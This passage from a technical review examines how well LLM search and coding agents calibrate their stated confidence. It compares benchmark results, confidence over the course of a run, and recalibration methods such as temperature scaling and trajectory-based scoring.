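|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% | 16.0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% | 12.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% | – | – |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B | 2.3% | 77.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 15.6% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 10.3% | 35% |
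| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 13.3% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on both benchmarks but not the best calibrated on either. Models with similar accuracy sometimes had very different expected calibration errors (ECEs). GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both got about 30% of the Korean questions right, but their ECEs were 38% and 18%. On LoHoSearch, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within 3 points of each other in accuracy but 41 points apart in ECE, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain how overconfident Gemini was.

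Some of the LoHoSearch differences may come from the grading. Zhao and colleagues note that some models left out the confidence score. Suppose an agent gets 10% of the answers right and states 50% confidence on average, for an ECE of about 40%. If a fifth of its answers have no score and the grader records their confidence as 100%, average confidence rises to 60% and ECE to about 50%.

Neither benchmark tested the models without browsing, so these figures can't show whether search made the models more or less calibrated.

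### How hard questions raise calibration error

Benchmark makers choose questions that agents tend to get wrong, which can make even a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions at 60% confidence and gets 600 right. The benchmark makers then remove 500 questions that a similar agent answered correctly, including 450 that the first agent also got right. The first agent now has 150 right answers out of the remaining 500, an accuracy of 30%. If its confidence is still 60%, its expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from zero to 30 percentage points, although the agent hasn't changed.

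LoHoSearch dropped questions that an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in several attempts. Its ECE figures therefore describe calibration on unusually hard questions, and agents may be much better calibrated on everyday searches. But a good agent should lower its confidence when its searches are failing, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't excuse all of the error.

Results for the three models tested on both benchmarks show how much calibration error depends on accuracy. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 11 points lower on LoHoSearch than on K-BrowseComp, and its ECE was 16 points higher. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy was 14 points lower and ECE 17 points higher. Lower accuracy could account for most of the increase in ECE for these two models, with little change in confidence. For GLM-5.1, confidence also seems to have been higher on LoHoSearch.

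Easy questions limit how overconfident a model can be. The strongest models now answer more than 90% of the original BrowseComp questions correctly, so their average confidence can't exceed their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

Wrong answer keys can also raise calibration error. For 29% of LoHoSearch questions, human reviewers searched for a second valid answer and found none, but couldn't rule one out. If an agent found one and gave it with high confidence, the grader would count it as a confident mistake.

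### Accuracy at each level of confidence

A single ECE figure doesn't show which confidence scores a user can rely on. *BrowseConf* reports accuracy at different confidence levels for two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on the original BrowseComp. At 90–94% confidence, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 53% of its answers right, and gpt-oss-120b got a smaller share right. Above 95% confidence, accuracy was more than twice the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Below 70% confidence, accuracy was close to zero.

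When the agent stated 92% confidence, it was right about half the time, and when it stated 60%, it was rarely right. The stated confidence is still useful, because a program can have the agent try again when it is low. The instructions may have contributed to the failures at low confidence. They told the agent to assume that every question had an answer and never to report that it couldn't find one, so it had to guess when it had no good candidate.

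Confidence was also useful on LoHoSearch, despite the large calibration errors. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question. A single run was right 9.3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence was right 24.6% of the time, which was also better than taking the most common answer. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 38.3% of the questions, so the most confident answer was often right when any of them was.

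### Changing only the search tool

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to separate the effect of search results from that of the agent. For each agent, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the search engine, from the keyword-based BM25 to a neural one that found far more of the relevant documents.

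| Agent | Accuracy: BM25 | Accuracy: neural | Calibration error: BM25 | Calibration error: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

Calibration error fell for seven of the nine agents that reported confidence and rose for the other two, o3 and Qwen3-32B. The drop was usually smaller than the gain in accuracy. Sonnet 4 became 22 points more accurate, but its calibration error fell by only 5 points, probably because its confidence rose too. The figures don't show whether o3 was too confident or too cautious. They were calculated with the formula from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, so they aren't directly comparable with the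 five-bin results.

More searching didn't necessarily make calibration worse. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, the model went from about 2 searches per question to 24, and its calibration error with the neural search engine fell from 36% to 28%. The larger gpt-oss-120b also searched far more at the high setting, but its error barely changed. The higher setting also increased the amount of reasoning, so the extra searches may not have caused the smaller model's improvement.

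*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the evidence in this benchmark into other languages. With the neural search engine, accuracy dropped by about 16 to 23 points and calibration error increased. The agents generally searched more, possibly because the evidence was harder to find, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

These experiments vary the quality of search but don't test models without it. Model makers could easily compare calibration with and without search, but they rarely publish calibration figures of any kind. The closest substitute is an independent test in *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), in which GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 783 factual questions, once with built-in search turned off and once with up to two searches allowed.

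Search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52% to 85%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.27. Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 41% to 75%, and its ECE from 0.14 to 0.26. Kale concludes that search made both models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't produce these numbers. If GPT-5-mini had stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 84.6% right, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.154. Its reported Brier score was 0.31. Haiku's reported Brier score was 0.33, compared with the 0.25 it would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

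Either the models gave low confidence to many right answers after searching, or some of the figures are wrong. At least some of GPT-5-mini's figures must be wrong. Kale reports that the model searched on 681 questions and got 505 of them right. Even if it got every other question right, its accuracy would be 77.5%, which is lower than the reported accuracy. The test is therefore weak evidence for any effect of search on calibration.

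### Forecasting with retrieval

Forecasting studies more often test the same model with and without search, although they ask about future events instead of hidden facts. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) had nine open models estimate the outcomes of 216 prediction markets that had already closed. The models could search only Reddit posts written before a cut-off date, so they couldn't look up the result.

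Retrieval lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it gave its wrong forecasts less extreme probabilities, even though its accuracy fell from 66% to 60%. So retrieval can make a model more cautious, but Ye and colleagues don't report calibration error, and the Brier score alone can't show whether any model became too cautious. Three models still scored worse with retrieval than they would have by answering 50% every time.

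Retrieval did the most harm on entertainment questions, which mainly asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and without retrieval the models usually predicted this correctly. With retrieval, they read fans' excited posts and treated the excitement as evidence that the song would reach number one.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found that news retrieval worsened small models' calibration on 500 forecasting questions. A Qwen model's ECE rose from 0.183 to 0.343, even though it ranked the events slightly better (its AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.722). Its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, but only 15% of the events happened. The forecasts were therefore 18 percentage points too high on average without retrieval and 34 points too high with it, which almost exactly matches the two calibration errors.

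The mix of outcomes may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ye and colleagues chose nearly equal numbers of events that did and didn't happen. If a model raises every forecast from 35% to 50%, its Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.25 when half the events happen, but worsens from 0.17 to 0.25 when only 15% do. A tendency to raise forecasts after reading about an event would therefore hurt scores much less in Hindcast. Ye and colleagues also kept only markets with good coverage on Reddit, which favours retrieval. *CHAIN* (2026), another forecasting study, reports that the gains from retrieval vary and that more evidence doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts.

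Search also helps larger models unevenly. Lee and colleagues found in *TimeSeek* that search improved the overall Brier scores of all ten models. It helped every model on economics and sports but hurt six of them on science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 11% better than the market's when it made four to seven searches, but 12% worse when it made 13 or more. Claude decided how often to search, though, so it may simply have searched more on harder questions.

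## Confidence during a long search task

A benchmark that records confidence only with the final answer can't show when an agent became certain, so two research teams asked agents for a confidence score at every step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues tested whether these scores could reveal a failing search early enough to stop it. Lin and colleagues tested whether the scores were calibrated at each stage of a run.

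### Halfway and at the end

Li and colleagues used five open models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The questions came from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the run and left out runs with fewer than 11 steps.

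At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway figure only to 0.62.

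The next table shows what would happen if a program treated every run below a given confidence threshold as a failure. About 62% of all runs did fail.

| Point in the run | Cut-off | Flagged runs that failed | Failed runs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| End | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| End | 90% | 88% | 76% |

Halfway through a run, the 90% cut-off catches nearly every failure, but only because it flags nearly every run. Low confidence at the end of a run is a good reason to try again.

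Confidence ranked the runs well but was poorly calibrated. In a separate check, mean confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.463 halfway through and 0.342 at the end. Both ECE values equal the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if no confidence group was underconfident.

Confidence therefore fell by 12 points in the second half of these runs and was still far too high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every tool output adds confidence. Across all 15 combinations, final confidence was 15 points above its average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. With 31% of runs succeeding, those changes would average out to almost zero, so they don't suggest a steady rise, but the 12-point fall may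 not be typical of every model and benchmark.

What should an agent's confidence be halfway through? Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the right value at step t as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{the run succeeds} \mid \text{everything up to step } t)$$

One could estimate q_t by letting the agent continue many times from the same point and calculating the fraction of attempts that succeed. The average of q_t over all runs equals the overall success rate at every stage, so a calibrated agent's confidence in this check would have averaged 31% both halfway through and at the end.

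The low AUROC halfway through a search may partly reflect how unpredictable searches are rather than a fault, although that would not justify an average confidence of 77%. If every run still has a 31% chance of success at that point, because the agent has yet to find the page that matters, the right confidence is 31% for all of them and AUROC is 0.5.

A more serious complication is that, in the main experiments, the model was prompted to estimate how likely the current tool call was to return useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. A search can be useful in a run that later fails, so if the calibration check used these scores, the 46-point gap halfway through a run isn't purely overconfidence about the answer. The problem is probably smaller at the end, when a call meant to confirm an answer is useful mostly when the answer is right.

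Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B with two prompts about the final answer, and AUROC again stayed low until near the end. But both prompts asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer, so an agent that expects to change course could reasonably report low confidence and still succeed.

### Path switching

In the search for Francis L. Bartels, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it switched from the ambassador clue to the Nobel Prize clue and then combined the two. Stopping the run when confidence was lowest would have ended it one step before the agent opened the page on Bartels.

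Li and colleagues call it path switching when an agent drops one line of search for another. The agent's earlier confidence was then about a line it no longer follows. Agents are also sometimes confident in a promising line that later fails.

The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for 24 patterns of wording, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the method by hand on 200 BrowseComp runs of one model, GLM-4.7. Almost every switch it found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-ZH runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

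In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could explain this pattern if they cause more switches and also make confidence less informative, so Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded.

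| Questions | Accuracy | Switches per run | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.8% | 10.6 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 50.3% | 7.1 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 90.9% | 3.2 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence became more informative after the last switch in all three groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. But the evidence that switching causes the weak early signal is correlational, because nobody prevented agents from switching or forced them to. The steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more and has fewer chances left to go wrong. Confidence might become more informative then even in a run without switches. A better test would compare runs with and without a switch at the same distance from the end.

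### Coding tasks

Li and colleagues expected early confidence to be more useful in coding than in search. A search agent can easily drop a line of search, but a coding agent changes files, and those changes limit what it can do next. They tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on TerminalBench 2.0 with its average over the three search benchmarks.

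| Model | Search: 20% of run | Search: 50% | Search: end | Coding: 20% of run | Coding: 50% | Coding: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.789 |

Early confidence was more informative in coding for all three models. Coding runs also had fewer switches, at 2.1 per run compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp, which fits the explanation. Humanity's Last Exam fits it less well, because runs there averaged only 1.3 switches, yet GLM-4.7's AUROC during the search tasks was only 0.56 to 0.62. The comparison isn't exact, because the AUROC figures leave out short runs, which probably had the fewest switches.

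Other coding experiments had less favourable results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to fix problems in large code bases. At three points in each run, a second copy of the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
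|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Estimates fell for all three models, and Claude's ended up too low. But they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline was of little use for spotting failures. Part of the difference may be that the second copy judged work it hadn't done and couldn't run tests, whereas the TerminalBench agents rated their own steps and saw the output of their commands.

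In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents working on an easier set of coding tasks to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, of the ten models tested, became much less overconfident. Whether confidence rises or falls during a coding task evidently depends on the model and on who makes the estimate.

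### Stated confidence against token measures

Li and colleagues tested only open models because they needed the token probabilities. The next table shows AUROC for stated confidence and for perplexity, both taken from the last step of a run. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own tokens were on average.

| Model | BrowseComp: stated | BrowseComp: perplexity | Humanity's Last Exam: stated | Humanity's Last Exam: perplexity |
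|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.904 | 0.853 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.906 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 0.481 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.794 | 0.575 | 0.790 | 0.547 |

Stated confidence did better in every row, with the largest advantage for the two biggest models. Token measures clearly beat it in only one of the 15 combinations, Kimi on BrowseComp, where the average of the highest token entropy from each of the last three steps scored 0.818.

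Averaging a token measure over the whole run could reverse its relationship with success. DeepSeek's average perplexity had an AUROC of 0.273 on BrowseComp-ZH, so its failed runs usually had more predictable text than its successful ones. Trying new ideas may make an agent's text less predictable and its search more successful, but the experiment didn't test this.

For two models, Li and colleagues also measured how well the answers from all eight attempts agreed. Stated confidence from a single run did better on both browsing benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the entropy of the eight answers did better, though it requires eight runs instead of one. For GLM-4.7, entropy had an AUROC of 0.822 there, compared with 0.744 for stated confidence.

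### Hard questions or failing runs?

The entropy of the eight answers is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. It still reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on BrowseComp, so a high AUROC can come largely from recognising which questions are hard.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within each task, because all ten attempts get the same score. In larger data sets, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to compute an AUROC compared attempts at different tasks or by different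 models.

Early predictors based on the agent's behaviour or internal activations mostly scored 0.50 to 0.55 when the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task. That comparison didn't include stated confidence. Li and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty, and the figures of 0.74 to 0.82 after the last switch suggest that late stated confidence reflects more than difficulty. This check is only partial because each group still mixes many questions. The TerminalBench results have no such check, so the agents may simply have recognised early which tasks were hard.

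The same doubt applies to signals that seem to predict failure earlier than stated confidence does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In a crafting game and a simulated shop, the classifiers usually predicted failure within the first few rounds, before the agents' visible behaviour showed much sign of it. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that similar classifiers averaged only about 0.51 within a task for two coding agents.

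Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's own confidence did better, at 0.933 compared with 0.806. So the measures that Li and colleagues compared, which were weak early on, don't capture everything one could learn from an unfinished run. However, some of GLM-5.1's early advantage may also come from recognising hard questions.

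### Calibration error over checkpoints

Lin and colleagues asked agents directly for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They call each such forecast a checkpoint, and their trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) compares it with the final outcome of the run:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

This is the ECE formula with n checkpoints in place of answers. Confidence group m contains n_m checkpoints, conf_m is their average confidence, and success_m is the share of them that come from runs that eventually succeeded. Longer runs contribute more checkpoints, so a run with 40 steps counts ten times as much as one with four.

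The formula puts early and late checkpoints in the same groups, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose 100 runs all have 60% confidence at step 1, and 70 of them will succeed. At step 21, 50 runs are still going, again with 60% confidence, and 20 of those will succeed. Confidence is 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 21. But 90 of the 150 checkpoints, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero.

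Something similar happened when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. Its TC-ECE was 0.125. The next table breaks the results down by step and also shows the gap after recalibration fitted to all steps together.

| Step | Success rate of runs that reached it | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Gap after recalibration (points) | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
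| 1 | 65.7% | 49.0% | −16.6 | −7.2 | 300 |
| 2 | 65.9% | 63.4% | −2.5 | −2.7 | 299 |
| 3 | 68.0% | 84.2% | +16.3 | +1.4 | 256 |
| 4 | 34.5% | 62.4% | +27.8 | +26.3 | 55 |
| 5 | 27.6% | 55.9% | +28.3 | +31.6 | 29 |
| 6 | 13.3% | 45.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 | 15 |

The agent started underconfident and ended up badly overconfident, yet its average confidence over all 954 checkpoints was only about 1 point too high. Recalibration cut TC-ECE to an apparently excellent 0.028, but left the late errors as large as before or larger. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far confidence is too high or too low at each step, alongside TC-ECE.

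Models in the other three tests were also more overconfident late in the run. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 25 points early and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The other two tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten, and Llama 3.1 8B's went from 30 to 83 points too high.

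### Counting steps instead of asking the agent

Lin and colleagues tested whether stated confidence adds anything by comparing it with a model that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far.

| Test | TC-ECE: stated | TC-ECE: step count | AUROC: stated | AUROC: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
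| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps was far better than stated confidence on both measures, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so it ranked runs worse than chance. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen were too uncertain to show which method was better. Gemini's runs were so short that step count had no predictive value (an AUROC of 0.495). Its stated confidence ranked runs better than step count did, but was much worse calibrated.

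The comparison of calibration errors slightly favours the step count, because Lin and colleagues fitted it to completed runs, while the agents had no such data. Recalibrating Llama's confidence brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same score of about 11%. Raghu and colleagues propose applying a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, at every step and taking a weighted average, which would penalise such uniform scores. Llama's recalibrated confidence had a Brier score of 0.098, worse than the step count's 0.089.

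### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that agents were far too confident at the end of their runs. But in Li and colleagues' check, overconfidence shrank during the run, while Lin and colleagues found that it grew. Much of this conflict comes from which runs they compared. Li and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of each run, so every point includes the same runs and the success rate stays at 31%. Lin and colleagues counted steps, so runs that finish early drop out and the remaining ones are mostly failures.

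In the HotpotQA table, mean confidence rose sharply over the first three steps, but by step 6 it was slightly lower than at step 1. Overconfidence grew because the success rate of the runs still going fell from 66% to 13%, not because the agent became more certain with every page. The agent didn't lower its confidence enough to account for still searching when most runs had finished.

Someone watching a live agent knows how many steps it has taken but not what fraction of the run is over. Measuring by fraction can make an early signal look better than it is. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests, a predictor's AUROC was 0.630 when measured a quarter of the way through the run but 0.566 when measured after a fixed number of steps at a similar depth, because the fraction revealed the run's final length. Li and colleagues' halfway results were weak even with this possible advantage.

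The two studies also disagree about how well final confidence ranks runs. Lin and colleagues' AUROC figures combine checkpoints from all steps, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found at the last step. Their tests also used different models and mostly shorter searches. The ALFWorld results raise doubt about whether lasting changes make early confidence informative. Actions in ALFWorld change the simulated house, but stated confidence was still close to chance for one model and below chance for the other.

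The ALFWorld results also show why the wording of the prompt matters. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast for the whole task was much too high late in the run, but its confidence in each action was too low throughout. Li and colleagues' main prompt was about the current step and Lin and colleagues' forecasts were about the whole task, so we shouldn't expect the two sets of scores to move together.

Neither team varied the tool outputs, so neither can say how much of the late overconfidence comes from reading them. Calibration can worsen even without tools. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the calibration error of a score based on token probabilities rose from 0.186 to 0.312 over eight steps of ordinary written reasoning. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests that tools could add to this when an agent confidently takes a wrong action, gets a misleading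 output and becomes more certain at the next step. One could test this by replacing a single output in the middle of a long search, as Xu and colleagues did with customer records, and comparing the agent's forecasts of success from then on.

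## Correcting confidence without retraining the model

The simplest remedy for an overconfident agent is to adjust its confidence score after the model produces it. This doesn't change the answers, but it can reduce calibration error, and some methods also make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Other methods have the agent reconsider or start again when its confidence is low, which can produce more right answers without making the confidence more accurate.

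### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a single confidence c, the score is the log-odds, and the new confidence c′ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. At a temperature of 1.5, 96% becomes 89% and 90% becomes 81%. People usually choose the temperature by testing the model on questions with known answers. The adjustment keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

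Xuan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their trained search agents. For the 3-billion-parameter agent on Natural Questions, ECE fell only from 0.528 to 0.500, and AUROC stayed at 0.600. For Qwen3-4B, whose confidence was less uniform, ECE fell from 0.452 to 0.380. They fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it, so a better value would probably have reduced ECE further. Temperature scaling also leaves a stated confidence of 100% unchanged at any temperature, which may partly explain the small effect.

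Temperature scaling could not have fully corrected these agents' confidence, because a confidence above 50% stays above 50% however large the temperature is. The 3B agent got 27.4% of HotpotQA questions right, so if its confidence is always above 50%, scaling can't reduce its ECE on that dataset below about 0.23.

Zhang and colleagues did fit the temperature in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, and their results are close to this limit. They used the average token confidence from an agent's last step. Scaling reduced ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, which is still very high. The Brier scores imply that the agent got about 37% of the GPQA questions and 10% of the exam questions right, so a constant confidence of 50% would have given ECEs of about 0.13 and 0.40.

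*BrowseConf* describes Platt scaling as fitting a sigmoid curve to a model's scores. This method avoids the problem by also adding a constant to the log-odds. It can lower a confidence of 96% to 10% if answers given with 96% confidence are right only 10% of the time. But it also normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so ranking them better requires extra information.

### Checking the answer against the documents

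For an answer based on a retrieved document, one obvious thing to check is whether the document supports it. Soudani and colleagues use this to correct an uncertainty score U:

$$U' = (k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_1 - k_3 R_2)\,U$$

E measures how closely the answer given with the document matches the answer from memory. R_1 measures how well the document supports the answer from memory, and R_2 measures how well it supports the answer given with the document. All three range from 0 to 1. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights using 300 questions per dataset, looking for values that satisfied their axioms more often and raised AUROC.

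In the most successful version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck supplies R_1 and R_2, and the weights k_1 to k_4 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. In the stadium example, with a document that correctly names Old Trafford, suppose that E, R_1 and R_2 are always exactly 0 or 1. The correction then works like this:

| Answer from memory | Answer with the document | Uncertainty is multiplied by |
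|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | 0.20 |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | 0.30 |
| Wembley | Wembley | 1.15 |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | 1.15 |

The correction depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer. For Llama 2 with documents from Contriever, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. The gain depends on how well the checker judges support. A version that estimated support from how far the document shifted the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.671 on Natural Questions, slightly below the uncorrected 0.675.

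The correction helped less in the cases that had looked most worrying, where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. When Llama 2 did this on Natural Questions, semantic entropy rose in 36% of cases without the correction and in 47% with it. Multiplying by 1.15 often doesn't offset the drop in entropy that the document caused. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from lowering the uncertainty of supported answers. The correction doesn't improve calibration, because the corrected score isn't a probability.

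Like the axioms, the method relies on documents being true. If a web page wrongly names Wembley and the model switches its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley, the page supports the new answer. The correction then multiplies the model's uncertainty by 0.30, which would make the agent appear much more confident in a wrong answer.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata handle false passages better in principle, because they train a small model to predict whether a passage will lead a particular language model to the right answer. To create the training data, they give the language model one passage at a time and score the passage's utility:

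$$v = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e is how strongly the passage supports that answer. A clear, correct passage scores close to 1, while a false passage that leads the model to a wrong answer can't score above 0.5. The small model learns to rank the more useful of two passages higher and to predict whether the answer will be right. For a new question, it scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score is used as the confidence signal.

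Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata report that estimating confidence from the predicted utility of each passage matches or beats methods that sample many answers, and uses much less computation per question. Reordering the passages by predicted utility also made the language model's answers more accurate. Each combination of language model and question set needs its own predictor.

The estimator would also need changes to work throughout an agent's long search. Because it takes the highest score among the passages, confidence can't fall as the agent collects more of them, even if a new page contradicts an earlier one. The small model doesn't take the agent's answer as input either, so it gives the same score whichever of two conflicting pages the answer is based on.

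### Scoring the whole run

Zhang and colleagues propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote during a finished run to estimate whether it succeeded. The method doesn't read the tool outputs or the answer. It first reduces each run, whatever its length, to 48 numbers.

| Type of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Average change in confidence between steps, largest drop |
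| Position | 14 | Confidence and entropy in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, average tokens per step |

The next step is to fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}$$

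Zhang and colleagues fitted it to runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked as successes or failures, with about 500 runs for most question sets. They used such a simple model because labelled runs are expensive to collect. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks gave less stable results. One version of the method keeps all 48 features. Another penalises the size of the weights in a way that sets many of them to zero, and it usually does better. The next table shows its results on three question sets.

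| Confidence score | Short factual questions: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step token confidence | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

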